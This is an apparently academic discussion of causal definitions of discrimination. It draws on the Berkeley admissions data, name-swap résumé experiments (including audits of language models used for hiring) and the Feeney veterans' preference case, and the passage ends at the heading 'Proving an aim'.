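A direct effect of sex on admission is the easy case. The harder question is what to make of the indirect route, and Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, handle it by labeling variables. A resolving variable is one that A influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if the graph contains a directed path

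A → V₁ → … → Vₖ → Ŷ

on which none of the V's is resolving. A direct arrow from A to Ŷ always counts, since nothing lies on it.

They also define a proxy, as a variable downstream of A that someone has chosen to label as one. They have in mind something observable, such as a name, that correlates with A and should not affect the decision. A decision rule is free of proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if, for all values p and p′,

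P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′))

Whether the two departments show discrimination depends on whether department choice is labeled a resolving variable or a proxy, even though the graph and the numbers are the same in both cases. If it is a resolving variable, it blocks the only path from sex to admission, and there is no unresolved discrimination. If it is a proxy, the university is guilty of proxy discrimination, because moving people from English to Engineering raises their chance of admission from 20 to 60 percent. Kilbertus and colleagues connect the labels to two attitudes. A skeptic objects to every path from A unless a resolving variable justifies it, while someone more benevolent accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy.

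"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" also proves a limit on the statistical measures from the COMPAS dispute. Even after someone has chosen the resolving variables, no criterion computed only from the joint distribution of the attribute, the features and the outcome can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. This is because two different causal graphs can generate the same distribution, and the predictor may discriminate in only one of them.

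### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a criterion that needs no labels. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with all that would have followed from it. Formally, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

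Here U stands for the background variables, and the subscript A←a′ means setting A to a′ in the equations. Both sides condition on the person's actual features and group.

Computing the counterfactual for a woman who applied to English takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses her choice to narrow the range of her background number, U_D. Since she chose English, U_D lies between 0.2 and 1. Action sets A to "man", and prediction runs the equations again. As a man she would have chosen Engineering if U_D were below 0.8, which has a probability of 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent. Her chance of admission would then have been 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. Her actual chance was 0.2, so the university treats her unfairly by this criterion, although English treats men and women alike.

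Even if the university can set a separate admission rate for each sex in each department, it can comply only by giving every applicant the same chance of admission, which is 40 percent if there are still 80 places. Women in Engineering would also have applied there as men, so both sexes need the same rate e in Engineering. Men in English would also have applied there as women, so both sexes need the same rate h in English. For women in English, the criterion requires h = 0.75e + 0.25h, so h must equal e.

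*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the Berkeley graph, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, meaning equal admission rates for men and women across the whole campus. Bickel and colleagues called that campus-wide comparison misleading. Kusner and colleagues also define a path-dependent variant of counterfactual fairness that exempts the path through department choice. For Berkeley, testing this variant means comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department.

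The criterion is more attractive in their example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple linear version, the taste for red cars is X = αA + U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, and the accident rate is Y = βU. An insurer that looks only at X overcharges members of that race, but one that also uses A can recover U = X − αA and make its premiums fair by charging for aggressiveness alone.

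A counterfactual depends on more than the data, however. The figure of 50 percent for the woman in English assumed that the same number U_D governs what she would choose as a woman and as a man. Suppose instead that the two choices are unrelated. The admissions table and the effect of every intervention stay as they were, but her chance as a man becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. Before anyone can apply the criterion, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out, someone has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes them close to the actual one. (Whether it makes sense to vary race by itself is a further difficulty.)

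### Which pathways are acceptable

Even if the gap in Berkeley's admissions runs through department choice, it follows that Berkeley did not discriminate only if that pathway is fair. We cannot tell whether it is from the graph A → D → Ŷ or the admissions table, because both are consistent with three different explanations. Women may have applied to English because they liked literature and accepted the lower chance of admission. Their schools may have steered them away from mathematics years before. Or the engineering faculty may have had a reputation for treating women badly, which would make the faculty partly responsible for women choosing English.

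The university might also limit funding for English, and so keep the department small, because it attracts women. If English had enough places to admit 60 percent of its applicants, the women's overall admission rate would rise to 60 percent without anyone changing departments. Comparing men and women within English would not reveal this policy, because a man who applies there has the same low chance of admission as a woman. The graph cannot represent the policy either, because it describes individual applicants. No single applicant's sex affects the budget, which depends on the makeup of the whole applicant pool.

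The law does not assume that intermediate steps are legitimate either. In *Griggs*, race affected who had a diploma, which affected promotion, much as sex affects department choice, which affects admission. The Supreme Court treated the company's reliance on diplomas as the violation rather than as a justification for the racial gap in promotions.

Defenders of causal definitions reply that the graph at least makes the moral judgment explicit. Kilbertus and colleagues want people to debate what to assume about the process that produced the data instead of looking for a single correct statistical criterion. Two people can agree on the Berkeley data and the causal graph and disagree only about whether the university is responsible for where women apply.

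This is an advantage, but it does not justify the labels. Binkyte and colleagues suggest that experts in the relevant field help to draw the graph and sort the intermediate variables into "explaining" ones, which excuse a disparity, and "proxy" ones, which do not. In their hiring example, where the attribute is political belief, a record of community service is explaining and a home address is a proxy. An expert on graduate education could say a good deal about why women chose English, but that expertise does not settle whether the university must compensate for those reasons.

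A causal path that begins innocently can still lead to unfair treatment. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, imagine people whose racial identity includes a preference for staying out of the "rat race", and who earn less as a result. Their lower incomes don't result from any wrong done to them. Yet it would seem unfair for a criminal court to treat low income as evidence of guilt and so convict more innocent people from that racial group. Similarly, applicants' free choice of English might excuse a university's admission rates, but not every later use of the fact that they studied English.

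### Unmeasured causes

Comparing men and women within a department shows the direct effect of sex only if nothing unrecorded influences both where people apply and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection with Bickel in the 1970s, using an applicant's state of residence as the hidden cause. Academic preparation could also be a hidden cause. Suppose the English department receives applications from 80 women, 32 of them well prepared, and 20 men, 4 of them well prepared. The committee admits all 4 of the well-prepared men and only 16 of the well-prepared women. Both sexes have an admission rate of 20 percent, yet a well-prepared woman is half as likely to be admitted as a well-prepared man.

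Bickel and colleagues had to assume that male and female applicants in a given field were equally qualified. They called this assumption "clearly false in its most extensive sense" because women had less preparation in mathematics, and they thought it would be enormously difficult to check against test scores and grades.

Bhadane and colleagues reanalyze the six largest departments while allowing for any unrecorded cause of both department choice and admission. If sex has no direct effect, then every department d must satisfy

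max over a of P(D = d, Ŷ = 1 | A = a) + max over a of P(D = d, Ŷ = 0 | A = a) ≤ 1

The first term is the share of applicants who applied to d and were admitted, taken for whichever sex has the larger share. The second term is calculated the same way for applicants who applied to d and were rejected. A sum above 1 would prove a direct effect, given their other assumptions. They drew a million samples from the range of probabilities that fit the data, and none violated the inequality, but this does not clear Berkeley. They conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these data because the figures fit some models with a direct effect and some without one.

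The test could not have detected discrimination here. Department C received 12 percent of the men's applications and 32 percent of the women's, so even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been only 0.44. That result could in principle occur without discrimination, if every man who applied to C was outstanding and every woman hopeless. Because that explanation is implausible, researchers could answer the objection by setting plausible limits on the strength of the hidden causes, or by measuring them.

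Even without hidden causes, equal admission rates do not rule out that sex affected individual decisions. In an example adapted from Bhadane and colleagues, a department tosses a coin for each applicant and admits men on heads and women on tails. Half of each sex gets in, but every decision would have gone the other way had the applicant's sex been different. The department still satisfies the formula for counterfactual fairness, because the formula compares probabilities, not individual results.

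This is more a problem for proving discrimination than for defining it. It may no longer be possible to establish whether sex influenced the committees in 1973, but a causal definition of discrimination would still be correct. However, a regulator who has to decide cases would find a table of error rates much more useful than a definition that so often leaves cases undecidable.

### When a fair policy is worse for everyone

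Nilforoshan and colleagues ask what would happen if colleges used causal criteria to design their admissions. Some of the criteria they consider, like those above, limit the effect of race on decisions. Others are causal versions of the error-rate measures. For example, counterfactual equalized odds requires a college to admit the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not.

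They suppose that the people with a stake in the college care about two things, graduation and diversity. The value of admitting an applicant with features x is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group, otherwise 0)

where λ is zero or more and differs from person to person. They prove that for almost every possible population, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost", the policies that satisfy these causal criteria are strongly Pareto dominated: some other policy is better in the eyes of everyone with preferences of this kind. In the college example, the constrained policies produce fewer graduates and a less diverse class. Under one prominent criterion the college has to give every applicant the same probability of admission, whatever their qualifications or race.

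The university with two departments also ended up giving every applicant a 40 percent chance of admission. A university that assigned places by lottery would admit about 40 men and 40 women. One that chose the 40 strongest men and the 40 strongest women would have the same balance of sexes and more graduates, so it seems unlikely that anyone would prefer the lottery.

One could answer that the result concerns the design of policies, whereas a definition of discrimination only has to identify it. A ban on torture also prevents some convictions, and nobody takes that as evidence that the law defines torture wrongly. The preferences in the theorem also cover only who ends up at the college. Someone who objects to how the college chose, for instance because it kept separate lists by race, could reject the supposedly better policy without inconsistency. This defense is weaker when the constrained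 policy admits fewer members of the group that the criterion is meant to protect. The criterion then needs a justification other than their interests, and the formulas do not contain one.

### Causal equal protection

Di Bello and colleagues try to keep the causal approach without condemning every effect of race. In criminal trials, they distinguish predictive evidence, such as a violent childhood, from diagnostic evidence, such as a footprint at the scene. Predictive evidence makes it more likely that someone will commit a crime, while diagnostic evidence results from the crime. Suppose discrimination has made members of a minority poorer and so more likely to commit some crime. Race then affects convictions even in a court that relies only on footprints. But a guilty defendant cannot complain to the court that they would not have committed the crime if they had been white. An innocent defendant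 whom the jury suspects because of a violent childhood has a much better complaint.

Their principle, causal equal protection, therefore sets aside any influence that passes through the facts of the crime. With Ŷ = 1 for a conviction and Y = 0 for innocence, it requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a), do(Y = 0)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = b), do(Y = 0))

In other words, race must not change an innocent person's risk of conviction. Without the two do-operators, this would require equal false positive rates, which ProPublica complained that COMPAS did not have. With them, Hedden's coin example meets the requirement, because moving a person to another room would not change their score.

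The principle adds up the effects of all the remaining paths instead of judging each path separately, so it sometimes requires the explicit use of race. If segregation means that innocent Black people are more often near crime scenes, honest eyewitnesses will wrongly identify them more often. Di Bello and colleagues would admit such testimony but have the court give it less weight against Black defendants, enough to offset the higher rate of misidentification. Someone who thinks that each decision should ignore race will find this hard to accept. Adding up the paths also means that two separate prejudices could cancel each other out and the result would count as fair.

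They leave open whether the principle extends beyond trials. If it did, a natural question for Berkeley would be whether sex changes the chance of admission for someone who would complete the degree. In the two-department example, sex changes that chance from 52 to 28 percent, if ability to finish is unrelated to where people apply. Department choice would then have the same status as the violent childhood, and the university could not use it as an excuse. That verdict is clearer than the one from an unlabeled graph, but it still rests on the moral judgment that race or sex may influence a decision only through a person's real guilt or ability.

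### Putting a model in the committee's place

Suppose the university replaces its committees with a statistical model trained on their past decisions, and gives it only the applicant's department. The model learns an admission rate of 60 percent for Engineering and 20 percent for English. If discrimination is defined as the total effect of sex, this model discriminates against women by 24 percentage points, even if no designer thought about women and nothing in the model represents them. A causal definition applies to a decisionmaker without motives because the equation for Ŷ enters the calculation in the same way whether a committee or a computer carries it out.

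But the verdict also depends on where men and women apply. If the model used the same two numbers at a university where men and women chose departments in equal proportions, sex would have no effect on admission. An auditor with full access to the software can measure the direct effect of sex by changing the recorded sex and running the model again, but measuring the indirect effect requires knowing how sex influences where people apply.

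Access to the software is already difficult. Binkyte and colleagues describe a New Jersey case about TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program, in which experts estimated that reverse engineering the program would take up to eight and a half years. Reverse engineering an admissions model would recover only the equation for Ŷ. The equation for D would have to come from research on girls' schooling, departments' reputations and the university's budget.

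## Résumés with changed names: what it means to vary race alone

Experiments are the simplest way to measure the direct effect of race on a decision. A researcher sends out applications that differ only in apparent race and compares the responses. Social scientists call this a correspondence audit, and many treat it as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. It avoids the main weakness of the Berkeley data, in which unrecorded differences between applicants could have created a gap or hidden one. But résumés in the United States don't usually state race, so the researcher has to change something else, most often the name.

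### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They adapted real résumés from job-search websites and sorted them into higher and lower quality. Most employers received four résumés, two of each quality. In each same-quality pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one.

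Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates from the 1970s to pick names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not identify them as Black names, even though the birth records showed that they were.

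| | Lower-quality résumés | Higher-quality résumés | All résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback rate, white names | 8.5% | 10.8% | 9.65% |
| Callback rate, Black names | 6.2% | 6.7% | 6.45% |

Each group of names appeared on 2,435 résumés. White names received about 235 callbacks and Black names about 157, a difference of 50 percent. A white name helped about as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised the callback rate by 27 percent for white names but only 8 percent for Black names, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The racial gap was no smaller among employers that advertised themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers."

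Because the names were assigned at random, the gap must come from the names and not from the qualifications. It is less certain what the names conveyed to employers, and Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge in a footnote that their results are technically about "the racial soundingness of names". An employer who reads "Latoya" might imagine a poor family and object to that. But names more common among children of educated mothers did not draw more callbacks than other names of the same race and sex, as we would expect if employers were reacting to class. About 77 percent of the babies named Aisha had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 31 percent of those named Latonya, but Aisha's callback rate was 2.2 percent and Latonya's was 9.1 percent. This is evidence against the class explanation, though not conclusive, since employers respond to the background they imagine from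 a name, which may not match birth records.

### Changing one thing at a time

The experiment follows the logic of the but-for test, whose best-known recent statement is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat an individual worse "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that courts applying the test should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The protected attribute need not be the only cause or even the main one. If a crash happens because one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, both errors are but-for causes.

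Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare worker, soon after he joined a gay softball league. In the Supreme Court's opinion, Justice Gorsuch imagined two employees who are both attracted to men and are identical except that one is a man and the other a woman. An employer who fires only the man has treated him worse because of his sex, so the Court held that Title VII forbids firing people for being gay.

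The dissenters replied that if Bostock had been a woman attracted to women, the employer would have fired her too. Krishnamurthi and Salib, in *Bostock and Conceptual Causation*, explain that the majority saw two relevant facts about Bostock, that he is a man and that he is attracted to men. The second fact could also be described as attraction to his own sex. If we imagine Bostock as a woman, she must be attracted to men for the majority's description to stay true, but to women for the other description to stay true, so the instruction to change one thing does not settle which description to hold fixed.

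A résumé experiment also differs from a lawsuit because it measures an average, while Title VII protects individuals. The Court stressed that an employer who fires Hannah for being too masculine and Bob for being too feminine has broken the law twice, even if men and women fare equally well overall. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that 111 employers favored the white names and 46 favored the Black ones, but no employer saw the same résumé under both names, so the experiment can't show which employers would have decided differently if the name had been changed.

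The other difference is intent. Disparate treatment requires that the employer treated the person differently on purpose, and callback rates cannot establish that. The Court readily found intent in *Bostock* because an employer with a rule against gay employees has to take sex into account to apply it. It added that an employer who rejects everyone who ticks a box marked "Black or Catholic" violates the law even without learning which the applicant is. Someone wrote the rule in that example, but a recruiter who calls Emily and passes over Lakisha may not be following one.

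### The same test on language models

A researcher auditing a language model can give the same decisionmaker the same résumé under both names, which Bertrand and Mullainathan could not do. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) did this with 24,024 pairs of résumés for each of 14 models, and subtracted each model's callback rate for Black names from its rate for white names. It also compared men's and women's names, with 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models.

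Audits of this kind disagree about both the size and the direction of the effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an earlier audit with 42 prompt templates, in which the models' advice disadvantaged women and racial minorities, Black women most of all. In another, with 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favored names that sound white and female. The paper also covers a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants affected the results about as much as the applicants' apparent demographics did.

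*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested JEV, a specialized decision model, and leading generative models on 572 CVs and 11 job descriptions. It found small biases, particularly in response to names. But it used only two names per group, and notes that a name can also suggest nationality, class or age.

Stating the applicant's race outright removes that ambiguity. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) did this with models that anyone can download, and found that the direction of the bias depended on the wording of the job posting. The models favored non-white candidates over white ones when the posting used inclusive language, and did the reverse when it used coded language about cultural fit. An audit that averaged over both kinds of posting could report no effect of race even if race had affected the decisions in each. This may partly explain why the audits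 disagree, and it means that a figure for a model's racial bias is incomplete without the prompts that produced it.

### The modularity problem

So far the disagreements have been about measurement. A more fundamental objection is that no experiment can vary race alone, because race is not the kind of thing that one can separate from everything else about a person. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the argument in four steps, which run roughly as follows:

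1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is modular, meaning that one can intervene on race without also intervening on the other variables.
3. Race is socially constructed. Names, schooling and social position are part of what it is to be Black or white, so intervening on them is already intervening on race, and race is not modular.
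4. Therefore causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

Mossé and colleagues reject the conclusion of this argument, which comes from the philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) begins with religion. Attending Sunday Mass, they argue, is part of what being Catholic is, just as hydrogen and oxygen are parts of a water molecule. It is not a later effect of being Catholic, in the way that a broken window is a later effect of a thrown rock. A causal graph with arrows from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and "believes the Pope is infallible" would therefore wrongly show parts of being Catholic as its effects.

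Now suppose an intervention moves every Catholic from Sunday Mass to Saturday services at a synagogue. The graph implies that Catholicism would otherwise stay the same and have the same effects as before, but it would have become a different religion. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are making a claim about the category, and they accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass without changing the religion.

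They make the same argument about sex in the Berkeley graph. They call mathematics "a male-y thing". More men apply to study it and people associate it with men, and these facts are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. If so, the arrow from sex to department choice does not connect two separate things, and there is little basis for dividing the effect of sex on admission into a direct part and an indirect part.

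Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of attached earlobes to argue against treating sex as simply a bodily trait and everything else as an effect of it. In their example, an admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because her childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps wrong, but not in the way sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social significance. If schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, and other institutions treated them as a distinct type of person, then rejecting them would start to look like discrimination. The social patterns therefore make the trait morally important, but the causal graph treats those patterns only as effects of the trait. Phenomenal World makes a similar point about the résumé experiment, noting that nobody compares Katie with Claire, although employers may well prefer one of those names.

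Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, proposes a different definition, under which a decision is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces the social meaning of race in a morally objectionable way. This definition relies on what the philosopher Bernard Williams called thick ethical concepts, such as chivalry, which both describe and evaluate, and which only someone who understands the society can apply. Kohler-Hausmann illustrates the role of social meaning with an island where commoners step off the sidewalk whenever a Royal, who wears a purple cape, approaches. An experimenter who could show the islanders two walkers who differed only in the cape, with none of its other associations, would learn nothing about the debasement of commoners, because the cape would no longer mark anyone as royal.

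Researchers can still use résumé experiments under this definition. Kohler-Hausmann thinks they provide evidence of discrimination because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment whatever their race, and the experiments show employers treating them differently. But the definition threatens the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. If schooling and neighborhood are part of what race is, then a diploma requirement or a postcode is not a race-neutral feature that merely correlates with race.

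### How much the argument proves

Bertrand and Mullainathan's results offer the critics some support. The same credentials brought a smaller gain under a Black name, which suggests that the name affected how employers read the rest of the résumé. Mossé and colleagues mention other evidence that a racial cue changes how people interpret an applicant's hometown, university and work experience. Employers may therefore interpret the same credentials differently depending on the name above them. The experiment still isolated a cause, because only the name differed systematically, and changing how employers read the other lines is one way a name can have an effect.

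The argument about Catholics also depends on changing the whole category, whereas a résumé experiment changes one application at a time. Putting Jamal's name on a résumé doesn't change the social meaning of being Black. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that we care about individual results only as evidence of how categories work in general. That may be true of social science, but Title VII gives the individual a legal claim.

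The earlobe example is more persuasive, but it mainly explains why the law should protect people from racial discrimination and not from earlobe discrimination. Legislators have already settled that by listing the protected attributes. A court can rely on their list and ask whether race made a difference, without first working out why race matters.

The critics are right, however, that the but-for test isn't purely mechanical. In *Bostock*, its result depended on which facts about the employee one held fixed. Kohler-Hausmann's definition doesn't make such decisions easier. It requires an account of which categories structure a society and what justice demands, and she deliberately leaves both questions to others.

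### Perceptions, bundles and signals

Several writers have tried to defend the experiments by specifying more precisely what the experiments vary. In 2011 Greiner and Rubin proposed that the cause is perceived race. A perception occurs at a particular moment, and a name can change it. This suits résumé experiments well, because the applicants are fictitious and have no actual race.

Singh and Wodak (2024), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, give a further argument for explaining discrimination by what the discriminator believes. In their example, an employer sees the name Jamal and rejects the application. The employer's thoughts are the same whether Jamal is Black or white, so the employer's belief about Jamal's race, not his actual race, seems to explain the rejection. American courts are divided on cases where the discriminator is mistaken. When coworkers at FedEx Freight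 harassed Nathanial Burrage, a Black man, because they thought he was Mexican, a court ruled that Title VII did not cover people whose national origin others had mistaken. Other courts have extended antidiscrimination laws to them.

Mossé and colleagues object that the same problem recurs in Greiner and Rubin's proposal. If names and schooling are part of what race is, then perceiving someone's race involves perceiving those things too.

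Sen and Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a bundle of sticks, and that an experiment can change one stick at a time, such as a name. Kohler-Hausmann has objected that changing a stick could rearrange the bundle. For instance, if researchers flooded a city with résumés under the name Jamal, recruiters might come to see the name differently. That is a reason to keep experiments small, and they usually are. A greater weakness of the proposal is that it does not explain how to infer the effect of race from the effect of one stick.

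Weinberger argued in 2022 that a name is a signal of race and not part of it. Race normally influences employers through signals, so changing the signal reveals race's effect along that path. Researchers can estimate this effect even though nobody can change a real applicant's race, just as they can estimate the effects of smoking even though they cannot order people to smoke.

According to Mossé and colleagues, this reply works in general only if schooling, class and social subordination are also mere signals of race. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, which the critics deny. Mossé and colleagues are right about the general case. But for a résumé experiment, Weinberger needs only the weaker assumption that experimenters can change the name without changing the rest of the résumé, which they plainly can.

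### Crimson and red

All these replies put race, or a substitute for it, in the same causal model as names and schooling. Mossé and colleagues use two models instead, one more detailed than the other. Their example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. The low-level model has a variable F for the exact shade of an object, and the high-level model has a variable C for its color. An alignment function, τ, translates shades into colors:

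τ(crimson) = τ(scarlet) = red

τ(cyan) = τ(turquoise) = blue

Nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade, so F and C cannot both appear in one modular model. Yet it makes perfect sense to say that the bird pecks because the object is red. What matters is that the two models agree, a condition called causal consistency. Changing the shade and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then changing the color. For red objects this means

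P(peck | do(F = crimson)) = P(peck | do(F = scarlet)) = P(peck | do(C = red))

If the bird pecked at crimson objects but ignored scarlet ones, the equation would fail, and "red" would poorly describe what makes it peck.

Race takes the place of color in this scheme, and names, ancestry, appearance, schooling and social position take the place of shades. One alignment translates these features into a person's race. Another translates a whole person into a résumé by discarding everything that does not appear on it. Many possible people could have sent Greg's résumé, and most of them would be white, while most of those who could have sent Jamal's would be Black. If both alignments are causally consistent, then

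P(callback | do(Race = white)) − P(callback | do(Race = Black)) = P(callback | do(Résumé = Greg's)) − P(callback | do(Résumé = Jamal's))

The left side is the effect of race, and the right side is what the experiment measures. Race and names no longer have to be separable, because they never appear in the same model.

The equation may be false, however. Changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, also changes the likely race of the applicant, but it may affect callbacks differently from changing "Greg" to "Jamal". In that case there is no single effect of race to measure, only several effects that someone has to combine. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, Ebony had a callback rate of 9.6 percent, Aisha 2.2 percent and Emily 7.9 percent, which is not what one would expect if the names differed only in the race they suggested. But each female name appeared on only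 about 200 résumés, so chance could have produced these differences.

Language models allow a better check, since a researcher can test each name thousands of times. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. It treats the racial labels as shorthand for what the names signal, not as facts about the people who have those names.

Mossé and colleagues add that the comparison has to be morally relevant. If Jamal's résumé lists a school with hardly any Black students, the résumé represents a small and unusual group of people. The comparison with Greg still matters if Black and white graduates of that school deserve the same opportunities, but that is a moral judgment that does not follow from the equations. The equations also don't determine which features are part of race. The framework answers the objection that treating race as a cause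 is incoherent, but it leaves the critics' other questions open.

It can even express something like Kohler-Hausmann's view in causal terms. The question becomes how the employer would have treated Jamal if being Black did not have its present social meaning, rather than if he were white. No résumé experiment could answer that, since the test would require a different society.

### Reading race from text

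A well-run name swap shows that the name affected the decisions, and none of these objections undermines that finding. Whether this effect is also an effect of race depends on what race is. If the relevant cause is perceived race, it is an effect of race, provided that employers understood the names as the researchers intended. If race is a matter of appearance and ancestry, the experiment shows one way that race influences hiring. If names are part of race, the experiment shows the effect of that part, and it indicates the effect of the other parts only if the equation above is roughly true.

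A negative result proves much less, because a model that treats Emily and Lakisha alike may still mark down graduates of Howard University. Removing the names does not solve this either, since *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence from nine open-weight models that the text of an anonymized résumé still reveals the applicant's demographic identity. Vohra and Ravikiran's failure to find a significant gap is therefore reassuring only about the effect of names.

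A model that screens written applications encounters race only through text, so a researcher can replace an applicant's name and leave every other character unchanged. This makes the effect of the name easier to measure than with human employers. But the researcher still has to decide which changes to the text count as changes of race, using birth records, voter registrations or surveys. The model might respond to "Lakisha" because of associations it learned from its training text about Black people, poverty or a particular generation, and any of these could produce the same gap in callbacks.

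A survey like the one in Chicago makes it reasonable to assume that human recruiters took Lakisha to be Black. One can ask a language model the survey question too, but a correct answer would not show that the association between name and race influenced its hiring decisions. If discrimination requires perceived race, something in the model would have to play the role of the employer's belief, so it remains unclear whether the gap is racial discrimination. Weinberger's account does not require such a belief. It is enough that names carry information about race in the society where the employer uses the model, and that the model's decisions change with the names.

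## The Massachusetts veterans' preference: discrimination defined by the decisionmaker's aim

Under a reason-based definition, whether an employer discriminated depends on what the employer was trying to do, which callback rates in a résumé experiment do not reveal. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a strict version of this definition in constitutional law in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). The case concerned a hiring rule that kept many women out of the state's better jobs, although nobody had shown that legislators wanted that result.

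### An absolute preference for veterans

Massachusetts filled about 60 percent of its public jobs through its civil service. Applicants for official positions took an examination, and the state listed the names of those who passed in order of score. It then moved every veteran on the list above almost every nonveteran. A department with one vacancy had to choose from the top three names. Veterans could use the preference for life, as often as they liked. Most other states only added points to a veteran's score, usually five, or ten for a disabled veteran.

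Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, worked for the state for 12 years and repeatedly passed examinations for better jobs. In 1971 she earned the second-highest score for a post with the Board of Dental Examiners. The preference put her sixth, behind five male veterans, and the job went to a veteran with a lower score. Two years later she earned the third-highest score for another post but was ranked behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had scored lower. She sued in 1975, after the state abolished her job. She relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because Title VII, the employment statute at issue in *Bostock*, exempts veterans' preferences.

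At that time, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, over 98 percent of the veterans in Massachusetts were men. The main reason was that the draft had never applied to women, and for two decades federal law had also capped women at 2 percent of enlisted strength. Between 1963 and 1973, 54 percent of the men who got civil service appointments were veterans, against 1.8 percent of the women. Women received 43 percent of all appointments, but many of these were in lower-paid jobs for which men did not usually apply. The overall figure therefore overstated women's chances of getting the jobs that men also wanted, unlike the overall figures at Berkeley, which understated women's chances in most departments.

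In causal terms, sex affected military service, which affected appointments. The total effect of sex was large, but the direct effect was zero, since a female veteran got the same preference as a male one. The Court asked whether the law excluded women "because they are women or because they are nonveterans" and chose the second answer. It thus treated veteran status much as Kilbertus and colleagues treat a resolving variable. Openly sex-based military rules were part of the reason so few women were veterans, but the Court said the history of discrimination in the military was "not on trial in this case".

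### Four readings of "because of"

The trial court had ruled for Feeney because it found the consequences for women too inevitable to be unintended. One of its judges wrote that they followed from the preference as surely as heads must be down if tails is up. The Supreme Court agreed that legislators must have known that most veterans were men, but reversed. It held that a discriminatory purpose requires the legislature to have chosen or reaffirmed the law "at least in part 'because of,' not merely 'in spite of,'" the harm to women.

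"Because of" could require any of four things.

| Reading | What it would mean in Massachusetts | The Court's position |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility | Legislators passed the law out of dislike or contempt for women | Not required |
| Aim | They passed it partly in order to keep women out of these jobs | Required if the law does not classify by sex |
| Knowledge | They passed it knowing that women would lose out | Not enough, but can be evidence of an aim |
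| Criterion | They wrote "men first" into the law | Needs a strong justification whatever the motive |

A legislator can aim to exclude women without being hostile to them. He might be fond of women and still vote for the preference in order to exclude them, because he thinks that men have families to feed. The Court looked for an aim of roughly this kind, a "collateral goal of keeping women in a stereotypic and predefined place", and found none in the record. The opinion also uses words such as "invidious" and "antipathy", which suggest hostility, but its test does not require hostility.

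American law defines discrimination by the decisionmaker's aim only in some cases, as the last row of the table shows. A law that openly sorts people by race is presumptively invalid "regardless of purported motivation". Courts require proof of an aim only when a rule leaves out the protected attribute, as most statistical models used in lending and hiring do.

### Proving an aim

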